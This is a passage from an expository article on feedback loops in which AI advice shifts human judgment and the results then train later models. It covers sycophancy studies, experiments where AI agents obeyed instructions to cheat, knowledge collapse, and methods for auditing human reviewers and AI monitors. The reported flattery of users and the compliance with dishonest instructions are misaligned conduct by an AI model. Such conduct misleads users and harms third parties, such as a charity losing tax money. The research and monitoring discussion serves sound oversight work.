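Meng and Chen estimate that these processes make extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. They compared this estimate with the quarterly reports in which large American investment managers list their holdings. The similarity of two portfolios is 0 if they have no shares in common and 1 if they hold the same shares in the same proportions. The average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022.

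Managers' portfolios became more alike, but almost all of the change happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Other kinds of AI may have contributed. The growth of a few giant technology companies may have too, because it would make many portfolios more alike even if managers made no trades.

To separate AI's effect from such trends, the researchers used a statistical method that predicts each manager's AI adoption partly from how much of their early portfolio was in the 50 most widely held stocks. But managers who held many of those stocks might have become more alike anyway as the companies grew. The researchers checked for this in several ways and call their causal evidence "suggestive", which seems fair.

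One result does fit the idea of shared signals. In turbulent quarters, the spread of returns among managers who used AI was about the same as in calm quarters, while the spread among other managers grew by about 40 percent. This pattern would appear if AI users made the same errors in good times and bad, but the data are quarterly and include few crises.

Meng and Chen calculated the range of 18 to 54 percent from indirect estimates, not observed losses. Their formula uses three of these estimates: 0.70 for the share of firms using AI, 0.60 for the correlation of their signals and 0.28 for the feedback. They inferred the first from the trend in portfolio similarity, not from a count of AI users. They estimated the feedback from how slowly gaps between prices and estimated values close, but the slowness could also reflect investors taking time to learn. The three numbers multiply to about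 0.12, so the final range also depends heavily on λ, the doubtful part of the formula. The fund data are consistent with some growth in shared risk but give little support for its estimated size.

### Which links have markets shown?

The outage study gives fairly good evidence that some investors rely on AI, since they trade less without it, and weaker evidence that their decisions become less independent while they use it. Within minutes of losing ChatGPT, investors seem to have disagreed more and traded more against recent price movements. This suggests that ChatGPT changed their judgment while they used it but left their unaided judgment largely intact, at least in 2023 and 2024. Skill loss among investors remains an assumption in Meng and Chen's model.

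None of these studies shows an AI model getting worse because developers retrained it on decisions that an earlier model had degraded. Meng and Chen describe retraining as part of their feedback process, but the only feedback in their main equations is the effect of wrong prices on companies' values. They never fit a new AI model to investors' decisions.

Markets may also correct errors at this link better than the imaginary clinic does. A trading model can learn from later prices instead of from what investors decided, and companies' profits eventually show whether those prices were too high or too low. How well this works depends on how long the developer waits before measuring the price. In He's data, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling and recovered within days. A model would therefore learn that the sellers were right if it were trained on the next 15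 minutes of prices, but that they had overreacted if it were trained on the next five days.

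## Why might costs to other people drop out of the loop?

When investors overreact to a chatbot's advice, later prices can reveal the mistake. But other decisions harm people whose losses are never recorded in the data a model learns from. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision. A typical example is the drug resistance caused by an unnecessary antibiotic.

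Such costs can drop out of the loop in three steps:

1. The people who bear the cost supply no label or rating. The doctor records the prescription and the patient may rate the care, but the stranger who later catches a resistant infection does neither.
2. The recorded case often leaves the cost out. The patient's file contains the symptoms, the drug and the recovery, with no entry for resistance.
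3. Delegating the decision weakens the decision-maker's sense of responsibility, so the decision itself reflects less concern for others.

The first two were true of medical records long before AI. A model trained on those records could still learn some restraint, because many doctors hold back on antibiotics to protect people they will never meet. If doctors' conscience is the only way strangers' interests enter the data, a model trained after that conscience weakens has nothing else to learn restraint from.

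### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a planning officer uses an AI system to help decide which building projects to approve. One project would bring its owner a benefit of 10 and cost the neighbours 24. The officer approves a project when its benefit exceeds the neighbours' cost multiplied by a weight that represents how much the officer cares about them. At a weight of 0.5, the neighbours' cost counts as 12, and the officer rejects the project. If relying on the AI lowers the weight to 0.4, the cost counts as 9.6, and the officer approves it. The project then causes a net loss of 14, and the city stores the approval as the right answer for a project of this kind.

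If the records list the neighbours' costs, the next model can learn to apply the weight of 0.4, and its recommendations will be only as bad as the officer's decisions. Suppose instead that the records list only the benefit, and that half of the projects with a benefit of 10 cost the neighbours 4 while the other half cost them 24. At a weight of 0.5, the officer approves only the projects that cost 4. At 0.4, the officer approves all of them, and the model learns that every project with a benefit of 10 deserves approval, although the average one costs the neighbours 14.

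The neglect would grow from round to round only if relying on each new model further lowered the weight the officer gives to outside costs. If every round cut that weight by a fifth, it would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, then 0.32, then 0.26. The highest outside cost the officer would accept for a benefit of 10 would rise from 20 to 25, then 31, then 39.

### Quarrels in which only one side rates the advice

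When people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person usually never sees the conversation and can't rate the answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) first measured how often AI systems take the user's side. The 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, according to the published figure given in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*.

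The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. A model that answered at random would also have sided with the poster about half the time, so the comparison with human advice is better evidence that the models favour the user.

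Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to see how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. Some read an AI response that took their side, and the others read one that told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change their behaviour.

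| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Rated quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for such questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

*Each figure compares people who got flattering answers with people who got critical ones.*

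If a developer trained on these ratings, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the next model would flatter users more, and the person who was owed an apology would have had no say in the training.

Flattery alone probably has a smaller effect than these figures suggest. In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the critical version to treat whatever the user had done as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. No comparison group had a balanced adviser or no adviser, so part of the gap may come from constant criticism making people more willing to apologise. Likewise, people rated flattery above condemnation, but they might have liked tactful disagreement just as much. Some participants may also have had nothing to apologise for, since nobody asked the other person in their real quarrels for an account of what happened. And the study measured people's intentions a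 few minutes after the conversation, not whether they apologised.

An additional analysis suggests how the effect might work. The flattering answers mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to that person's point of view. This resembles the second step, except that the cost was missing from the advice rather than from the recorded case. Participants described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many didn't notice it was one-sided.

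### Letting a machine do the lying

People may also restrain themselves less when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so someone who falsely reported ten sixes would gain an extra 25 cents. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others chose how to instruct a simple program to report for them.

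| How participants reported the rolls | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues explain that people dislike seeing themselves as liars, and that a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it.

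The group that chose example data most resembles the feedback loop, because its participants chose labels. They picked one of three sets of past reports: one honest, one sometimes inflated, and one all sixes. About half picked a dishonest set. They never had to enter a false number themselves, since the program produced the false reports after learning from the examples.

Some of the decline comes from how the researchers counted honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the setting at one end counted as honest, so a person who carelessly picked one at random had a six in seven chance of being classed as a cheat. The main findings also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers, but careless settings would inflate those numbers too.

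Cheating in the die-roll game has no obvious victim, though the researchers lose money. To add a victim, Köbis and colleagues had people earn money and then declare it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for an AI agent and for a human one. They wanted the AI agent to declare 82.9 percent of the income and the human agent 85.0 percent, so using a machine instead of a person made only a small difference when a charity bore the cost. In a die-roll version with written instructions, it made no significant difference.

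The agents differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, even though refusing lost them money. AI agents complied about 60 percent of the time in the tax experiment and about 95 percent in the die-roll game. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much older than today's, so current rates could be quite different. A human agent who refuses protects the charity and also leaves an honest declaration in the records. If an obedient machine takes over the job, the charity loses that protection and the records lose the honest declaration, even if the person giving the orders is no more selfish than before.

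People used delegation to avoid responsibility before AI existed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people choosing someone to make donations for them tended to pick whoever would give least. The paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents can make people more cooperative. But in a collective-risk game, everyone in the group stands to lose if the members contribute too little. People who contribute are partly protecting themselves, so the result may not apply when only outsiders stand to lose.

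### Shared knowledge as a cost to others

Some costs to others fall on people nobody could identify in advance. A software engineer who works out the cause of a rare bug might post the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where it helps strangers for years. If an AI fixes the bug in seconds, the engineer is better off but may have nothing to post. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this externality.

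In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. A community shares general knowledge, such as how a disease works. Specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns the case at hand. A person who puts effort into a case gains specific knowledge and, as a by-product, adds a little to the community's general knowledge. Each contribution is so small that people ignore it when they decide how hard to work. The AI supplies only specific knowledge.

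Let X be the precision of general knowledge, e the effort each person makes, and N the number of people who pool what they learn. The stock then changes as follows:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [V + 1/(Xₜ + c·N·eₜ)]

Here c is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds to the stock, and V is how much the world changes from one period to the next. That change makes part of the stock obsolete.

People weigh effort against the better decision it leads to. Effort helps more when the stock of general knowledge is high, because the details of a case are more useful to someone who understands the field, and less when the AI is accurate, because the AI already supplies those details. A more accurate AI therefore reduces effort, which shrinks the stock of general knowledge, which reduces effort further.

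Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. The critical value is 4, at which a 10 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. This is the threshold because halving a small stock of knowledge cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, halving the stock halves the effort people make, so effort falls more slowly than the need for it and the decline eventually stops. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to an eighth, and once the stock is low enough it keeps shrinking toward nothing.

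With an elasticity below 4, a more accurate AI reduces the community's general knowledge but does not eliminate it. Above 4, the community can end up with either a large stock of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. A more accurate AI raises the starting stock needed to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy, the community's knowledge collapses regardless of the starting stock. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove, under a technical condition, that people's long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls.

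Pooling the work of more people helps, but with diminishing returns. In a very large community, the AI accuracy at which collapse becomes certain grows with the logarithm of the number of people whose work is pooled. A community that pools the work of a thousand people would need to pool the work of about a million to tolerate an AI twice as accurate.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge and, in the main version of the model, that the AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the second assumption in an extension where AI systems generate knowledge of their own. Some general knowledge then survives even a collapse, but the same forces still operate unless the AI can fully replace human effort.

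Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, raise five objections:

- Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Doctors and lawyers have licences, liability and reputations that give them reasons to keep learning.
- AI already produces general knowledge, such as the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. It could also help people write up what they learn, so that each hour of effort adds more to the stock.
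- The two fixed categories leave no room for new kinds of skill that people develop by working with AI.
- Earlier alarms about writing, printing and calculators proved wrong. Kallel and El Louadi concede that AI differs from these because it can replace a step of reasoning.
- Limiting AI's accuracy, one of the proposed remedies, is politically unrealistic because no company wants to make its product worse.

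The first objection is the most serious, because the predicted tipping point depends on a number nobody knows. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre that published the model, accepts that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode knowledge but not eliminate it. The imaginary clinic's doctors would be in one of these professions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and some people who like learning for its own sake.

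The best-known evidence for the theory comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of those discussions may have moved to places researchers can't see, such as private chats or company wikis. The site may also have already answered many of the lost questions, in which case little new knowledge was lost.

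The main version of the theory doesn't include retraining, and the AI's accuracy stays fixed regardless of how much people know. Kallel and El Louadi interpret the theory as predicting that AI recommendations will get worse as shared knowledge shrinks, but in the main equations the recommendations stay just as accurate and only become less useful. Adding retraining might slow the collapse the theory predicts, because a less accurate AI would give people a reason to work things out for themselves again.

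### When people know an AI will learn from them

The three steps assume that people don't think about outsiders when they produce training data, but some do when they know an AI will learn from their choices. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing.

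In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half of them learned beforehand that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. Compared with the other participants, they rejected more offers of $3 or less but treated fairer offers the same way. They might have been protecting their own future earnings, so a second experiment included people who were training an AI that only others would meet. These people also rejected more unfair offers. They took the effects on strangers into account, giving up money so that those strangers would get better offers.

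Fairness cost participants little money in this game because they received only 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same effect across five experiments. People who had trained an AI also kept rejecting more unfair offers when they played again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that this had become a habit. They also see a problem for developers, because data from people who know they are training an AI may not show how those people normally behave.

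The motive is unclear. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the future. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this. Some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. They could have earned more by teaching it to accept unfair offers, but they still rejected them.

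These results seem to conflict with those of Köbis and colleagues, where half of the people choosing training data chose dishonest examples. One difference is that the die-roll program earned money for the person who trained it, and the more dishonest its reports were, the more that person got. The ultimatum players were rejecting offers that felt unfair to them, so fairness to others and their own annoyance both gave them a reason to reject. Knowing that an AI is learning also doesn't make everyone kinder. Treiman and colleagues recall that in 2016 Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

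The ultimatum players also chose without AI advice, so the experiments don't show whether knowing that their choices will train an AI would restore a sense of responsibility that reliance on AI had weakened. A doctor who enters a diagnosis at the end of a long shift is probably not thinking about the model that will later be trained on it.

### Has anyone seen the neglect grow?

No study seems to have measured whether people care less about outsiders with each round of retraining. Cheng and colleagues tested people after a single reading or conversation, and Köbis and colleagues studied single acts of delegation. Neither team trained a new model on the resulting decisions and gave it to new people. Kallel and El Louadi find no evidence that the loop between AI use and shared knowledge has closed across a whole society. So the planning officer example assumes that the weight given to outsiders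 keeps falling after the first step, and the evidence for even the first step comes from tasks quite unlike planning.

The loop could also make people more considerate. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the critical answers mentioned the other person and their point of view more often, and people who received them were more willing to make amends. A developer could train a model to mention costs to other people without condemning the user. Suppose the planning officer's model described what the project would do to the neighbours, and this raised the weight from 0.4 back to 0.5. The officer would then reject the project, and the next model would learn from the rejection.

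A vague appeal to ethics may not stop an AI model from cheating when told to. In the die-roll game, three of the four models still cheated in most cases after a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, but a user who wants to cheat has little reason to add one. A developer who relies on user ratings also has little reason to build a more considerate model if users rate it lower, as they did the critical version of GPT-4o.

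## How can the loop be detected?

Doctors agree with a model more often when the model gets better, but also when their judgment drifts toward it, as in the tumour illustration. A clinic that wanted to know whether its model was changing its doctors' judgment would probably start with a figure it already has, such as this agreement rate, but a rise in the rate wouldn't by itself show which of the two had happened.

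Checking the model against what later happened to patients is safer, but the model can distort that comparison too. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes an old problem called verification bias, in which a test's result affects who gets a definitive check. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the model flags 70 of them. Doctors order a biopsy for everyone the model flags, but for only a tenth of the others. The records then contain 73 confirmed cases, 70 of which the model flagged, so the model seems to catch 96 percent of cases when it actually catches 70 percent.

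Feng and colleagues also simulated a sudden drop in the accuracy of a hospital model that predicts which patients will return. Monitoring that ignored the model's effect on treatment was sometimes the quickest way to detect the drop and sometimes one of the slowest.

### What a series of models can reveal

Hardt offers a way to measure the loop from the models alone. In his theory, if the developer uses no regularization, each change from one model to the next is b times the change before it, where b is the strength of the model's influence. Three successive models, f₀, f₁ and f₂, are enough to find it:

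b = (f₂ − f₁) / (f₁ − f₀)

When the doctors in the tumour illustration don't change, the first three models overestimate by 10, 8.4 and 7.12 millimetres. The successive changes are −1.6 and −1.28, and their ratio is 0.8, which is the correct weight. The doctors' contribution to each label is 8.4 − 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 millimetres. They supply the remaining fifth of the label, so their own bias is 0.4/0.2 = 2 millimetres, which is also correct.

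The clinic can calculate the ratio without knowing any tumour's true size, by running all three models on the same scan. For a 30-millimetre tumour, they would predict 40, 38.4 and 37.12 millimetres. From these predictions the clinic could work out that the doctors' unaided estimate is 32 millimetres, but not that this estimate is 2 millimetres too high.

The method is sensitive to noise because it divides one small change by another. If chance raised the third model's bias from 7.12 to 7.32, the estimated influence would be 0.68, and the estimate of the doctors' bias would rise from 2 to 5.1.

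The method fails even with perfect data if the doctors learn from the model. In that case, the biases of successive models are 10, 8.4 and 7.44. The changes are −1.6 and −0.96, and their ratio is 0.6, which the method takes as the model's weight. It then estimates the doctors' contribution as 8.4 − 0.6 × 10 = 2.4 and their bias as 2.4/0.4 = 6. In fact the model's weight is still 0.8, and the doctors' bias began at 2 and is rising towards 6. The method mistakes the bias they will eventually reach for a constant one.

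Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the model's influence if the signal changes over time. Waiting for more models doesn't help in this example, because a second clinic, whose doctors had always overestimated by 6 millimetres and gave the model 60 percent of the weight, would produce exactly the same series of models as the first forever. The model tripled the doctors' bias in the first clinic and left it unchanged in the second, so a history of models can't by itself reveal drifting judgment.

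*When Predictions Shape Reality* lists a method for telling whether a model or something else caused a change in the data. The method would not distinguish doctors who follow the answer on the screen from doctors who have learned to give that answer themselves, because the model is the cause in both cases.

The clinic therefore has to measure people as well as models. The table shows the results that four measurements would give in the clinic whose doctors learn from the model.

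| Measurement, in millimetres | At the start | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's estimates and the recorded ones | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Bias of the recorded estimates, compared with true sizes | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Difference made by hiding the model's answer | 6.4 | 0.04 |
| Bias of the doctors' unaided estimates | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Only the doctors' unaided bias gets worse. A clinic that relied on any of the other measurements would think that things were improving.

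### Withholding advice at random

An organisation can measure how much a model influences decisions by hiding the model's answer in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people under arrest must pay cash bail. The judge saw a recommendation from a risk-assessment formula in 948 of 1,891 hearings. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of those hearings, compared with 69.9 percent when the recommendation was hidden. The share of wrong decisions did not change. A model trained on the assisted decisions would learn from labels that matched the formula more often but were no more accurate.

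Nobody can observe what someone who had to pay bail would have done without it, but random assignment can still show whether the judge's decisions contained more mistakes with or without the recommendation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge decides 100 cases without the recommendation and requires bail in 25. Of the other 75 people, 10 commit a new crime. In another 100 cases, the judge has the recommendation and requires bail in 30. Of the other 70 people, 9 commit a new crime. Let U be the unknown number of people in each hundred who would commit a new crime if released without bail.

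Without the recommendation, the judge wrongly released 10 people and wrongly required bail from 25 − (U − 10), which makes 45 − U mistakes. With it, the judge wrongly released 9 and wrongly required bail from 30 − (U − 9), which makes 48 − U. Since U is the same on average in both groups, the recommendation added three mistakes per hundred cases, whatever U is.

Random withholding can also show that an algorithm helps. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection workers access to a risk score for a random subset of 4,681 referrals about possible abuse or neglect. Children in the group with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The workers investigated no more families overall and did not mechanically follow the score.

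The use of hospital records matters because the algorithm predicted whether a child would go into foster care, which depends partly on child-protection workers' decisions. Judging the tool by foster-care placements would have meant checking predictions of those decisions against the decisions themselves.

These trials measure the immediate effect of advice on a decision. In the clinic whose doctors learn from the model, that effect shrinks almost to nothing, because hiding the model's answer makes little difference once the doctors have learned to give it themselves.

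Withholding some advice can also change how people use the rest. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that people who see advice in only some cases may not develop the habits of people who see it every time. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that people responded more strongly to advice when they got it less often. A trial that hides half the advice may therefore give a wrong estimate of the effect of constant advice.

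Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing people instead of cases. Some people always have the AI and some never do, while others start or stop using it on staggered dates. They call the difference between people who have just stopped and people who never had it the "skilling effect". It is negative if using the AI has made people worse at deciding alone. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group.

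The staggered design needs many participants. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people whose reliance grew with use, and compared how accurately the two designs estimated the AI's overall effect. The staggered design was more accurate only with more than about 175 people when past use had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. Few clinics have that many doctors. The design also assumes that nobody retrains the model during the trial. Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changing behaviour at all.

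Outages, like the ones that cut investors off from ChatGPT, remove AI advice for everyone without any planning. But they are usually short, and doctors may put off difficult cases until the system returns. An outage also shows only how people decide without the AI on that day. To tell whether their judgment has changed, a clinic needs comparable records from before it adopted the AI.

### Testing people without the AI

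The most direct way to track unaided judgment is to test it repeatedly. Before the model is introduced, and every year afterwards, doctors would read a set of past scans without the model's output, and their readings would be compared with the known diagnoses. Each set should be equally difficult but contain new scans, because people remember cases. Some doctors who don't use the model should take the same tests, because otherwise lower scores on a slightly harder set could be mistaken for a loss of skill.

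Detecting a small decline takes many readings. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent, the clinic would need about 700 independent readings in each test, or 35 from each of 20 doctors. Tests also measure what people can do when they are trying, so if the Polish doctors had become less vigilant but no less skilled, they might still have done well on a test.

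If several doctors read each scan, the test can also show whether their errors have become more alike. Suppose each doctor is wrong on 20 percent of scans. If their errors are independent, two doctors are both wrong on 4 percent. If they are both wrong on 12 percent, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, although neither doctor has become less accurate. Some overlap is normal because some scans are hard for everyone, so the clinic should check whether the overlap has grown since the model arrived and whether the shared mistakes match the model's.

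Another way to measure overlap is to count what a group finds together. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. If a clinic's doctors learned the same blind spot from a model, their combined total would fall, even if each doctor improved enough elsewhere to keep the same individual score.

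### Checking current cases against the truth

Tests on old scans don't show whether the clinic's new records are right, so it needs the ground truth for a random sample of current cases, including those that both the doctor and the model called healthy. This is expensive because the errors may be rare. If one in a hundred patients called healthy has pneumonia, the clinic would have to do 500 extra laboratory tests to find about five missed cases.

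*When Predictions Shape Reality* describes prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a small verified sample with many model predictions. Suppose a model estimates the average size of 10,000 tumours at 38 millimetres, and measurements of a random 200 after surgery show that it overestimates by 8 millimetres on average. The corrected average is 30 millimetres. This can be much more precise than averaging the 200 measurements alone if the model's errors vary less than the tumour sizes do.

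Even accurately recorded outcomes can be hard to interpret if the model affects treatment. If nurses phone every heart patient the model flags, nobody learns how many would have returned to the hospital without a call. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals could assign some treatments at random with known probabilities. If one in ten flagged patients, chosen at random, got no call, the hospital would count each of them as ten patients when estimating the risk without calls. But if the calls are known to work, withholding them would be hard to justify.

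Without randomization, a hospital has to assume that it has recorded everything that affects both treatment and outcome. Most of the methods Feng and colleagues compared also require that similar patients sometimes get different treatments. That is less likely when the model is accurate, presumably because doctors then follow it almost every time. The hospital also needs to record the model's predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that developers need them to foresee how a new model would change outcomes.

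### Signs that reviewers have stopped checking

When people approve an AI's work instead of doing it themselves, software can record how they review it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't increase for more complex work. Other possible signs are that reviewers overrule the AI less often, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

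These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous. Suppose reviewers used to reject 10 percent of an agent's plans and now reject 4 percent. If only 4 percent of the plans are now bad, the agent has improved and the reviewers may be as careful as ever. If 10 percent are still bad, the reviewers are missing at least six in ten of them. Reviews may also get faster because the reviewers have become more skilled.

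Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. They also warn that a measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to improve their score. A reviewer who knows the software is timing them could leave each plan on the screen for an extra minute without reading it.

Planted errors make falling override rates easier to interpret, because the tester knows how many errors there are. Airports have used this method for years. Software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them. In the European Union, officers who score below a threshold must receive more training.

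Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who noticed more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the method does measure something about their ability to detect real threats. But officers found 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones.

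About 100 pictures per officer were enough to compare officers roughly, as long as the pictures weren't too easy. Results reliable enough to affect someone's job required more than 200 on average. Detection of the planted pictures rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. A clinic that kept reusing the same planted errors would have the same problem.

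Planted errors have also revealed weak checking in medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A single test can't show whether the physicians had become less careful or had never been good at the task.

AI companies don't seem to have published such tests of their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, found no such tests of the people who review AI agents' activity. Outsiders have, however, tested some of the companies' automated monitors with planted failures. By contrast, American clinical laboratories must process disguised samples with known results or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted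 errors probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

They also report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. If five of those 50 were planted, it would take 20 weeks to collect 100 results for the whole team.

Companies can also learn from errors that nobody planted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated research work, how much AI helped with the review, and when any defects were found. A growing number of defects found after human approval would be a warning, but it would come late and leave out defects nobody finds.

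### The smallest useful set of measurements

A clinic could distinguish improvement from decline by running the same test before it adopts a model and every year afterward. Each test would use a random sample of recent cases with verified diagnoses. Several doctors would read each case without the model, and after adoption, others would read it with the model. A few doctors who never use the model would read the same cases. The clinic would also run every past model on them, which costs very little.

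| Accuracy with the model | Accuracy without it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady or rises | The model helps, and the doctors can still check it |
| Rises | Falls | Patients benefit now, but the doctors are becoming less able to correct later models |
| Falls | Steady | The doctors follow the model's mistakes but could still judge well alone |
| Falls | Falls | Both the doctors' own judgment and the labels are getting worse |

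*Changes are relative to the doctors who never use the model. Accuracy with the model is compared with the doctors' accuracy before it arrived.*

If newer models repeat mistakes that the doctors picked up from older ones, the clinic has evidence of the whole loop. The doctors' unaided readings would also show whether their errors had become more alike. To find out whether the doctors had become less attentive to people outside the clinic, the clinic would also have to record, for example, whether each antibiotic prescription in the sample was necessary.

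## How can the loop be interrupted?

If a clinic's doctors have started to make the same mistakes as their model, the clinic could change how they use the model, which diagnoses it stores, how it trains the next model, or who else has a say in the training. Researchers have tested most of these remedies one at a time, and rarely over several rounds of retraining. Most of the evidence therefore covers a single link in the loop, and we have to rely on theory for the rest.

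### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The clinic could show the model's answer only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before they can accept a suggestion.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of these designs. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, helped by a simulated AI that was right three times out of four. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

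| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 48 percent of the time under the forcing designs. The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy people had lost because of the bad advice. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting.

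Overall scores were almost the same with and without forcing, which implies that people did roughly five points worse on the questions the AI got right. Forcing therefore doesn't help a clinic that cares only about today's patients. It might still improve the next model, because fewer of the errors in the training data would come from the old model, and scattered errors partly cancel out.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may reduce accuracy more when the AI is better. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who wrote down their own answers first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87 percent. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group did significantly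 better, by about nine points.

In the same trial, deciding first also left a record of the physicians' unaided judgment, which matters more for the loop. The second group scored 75 percent before consulting the AI, and the researchers kept those answers. A clinic that did the same would have an unaided label for every case. It could treat the patient according to the doctor's final answer and train the next model on the first one. Cases took about a minute longer than when the AI went first, though that difference could be due to chance.

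The clinic would also have to keep the doctor's answers from influencing the model's. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but found signs that it anchored on them anyway. Software can prevent this by generating the model's answer before giving the model the doctor's.

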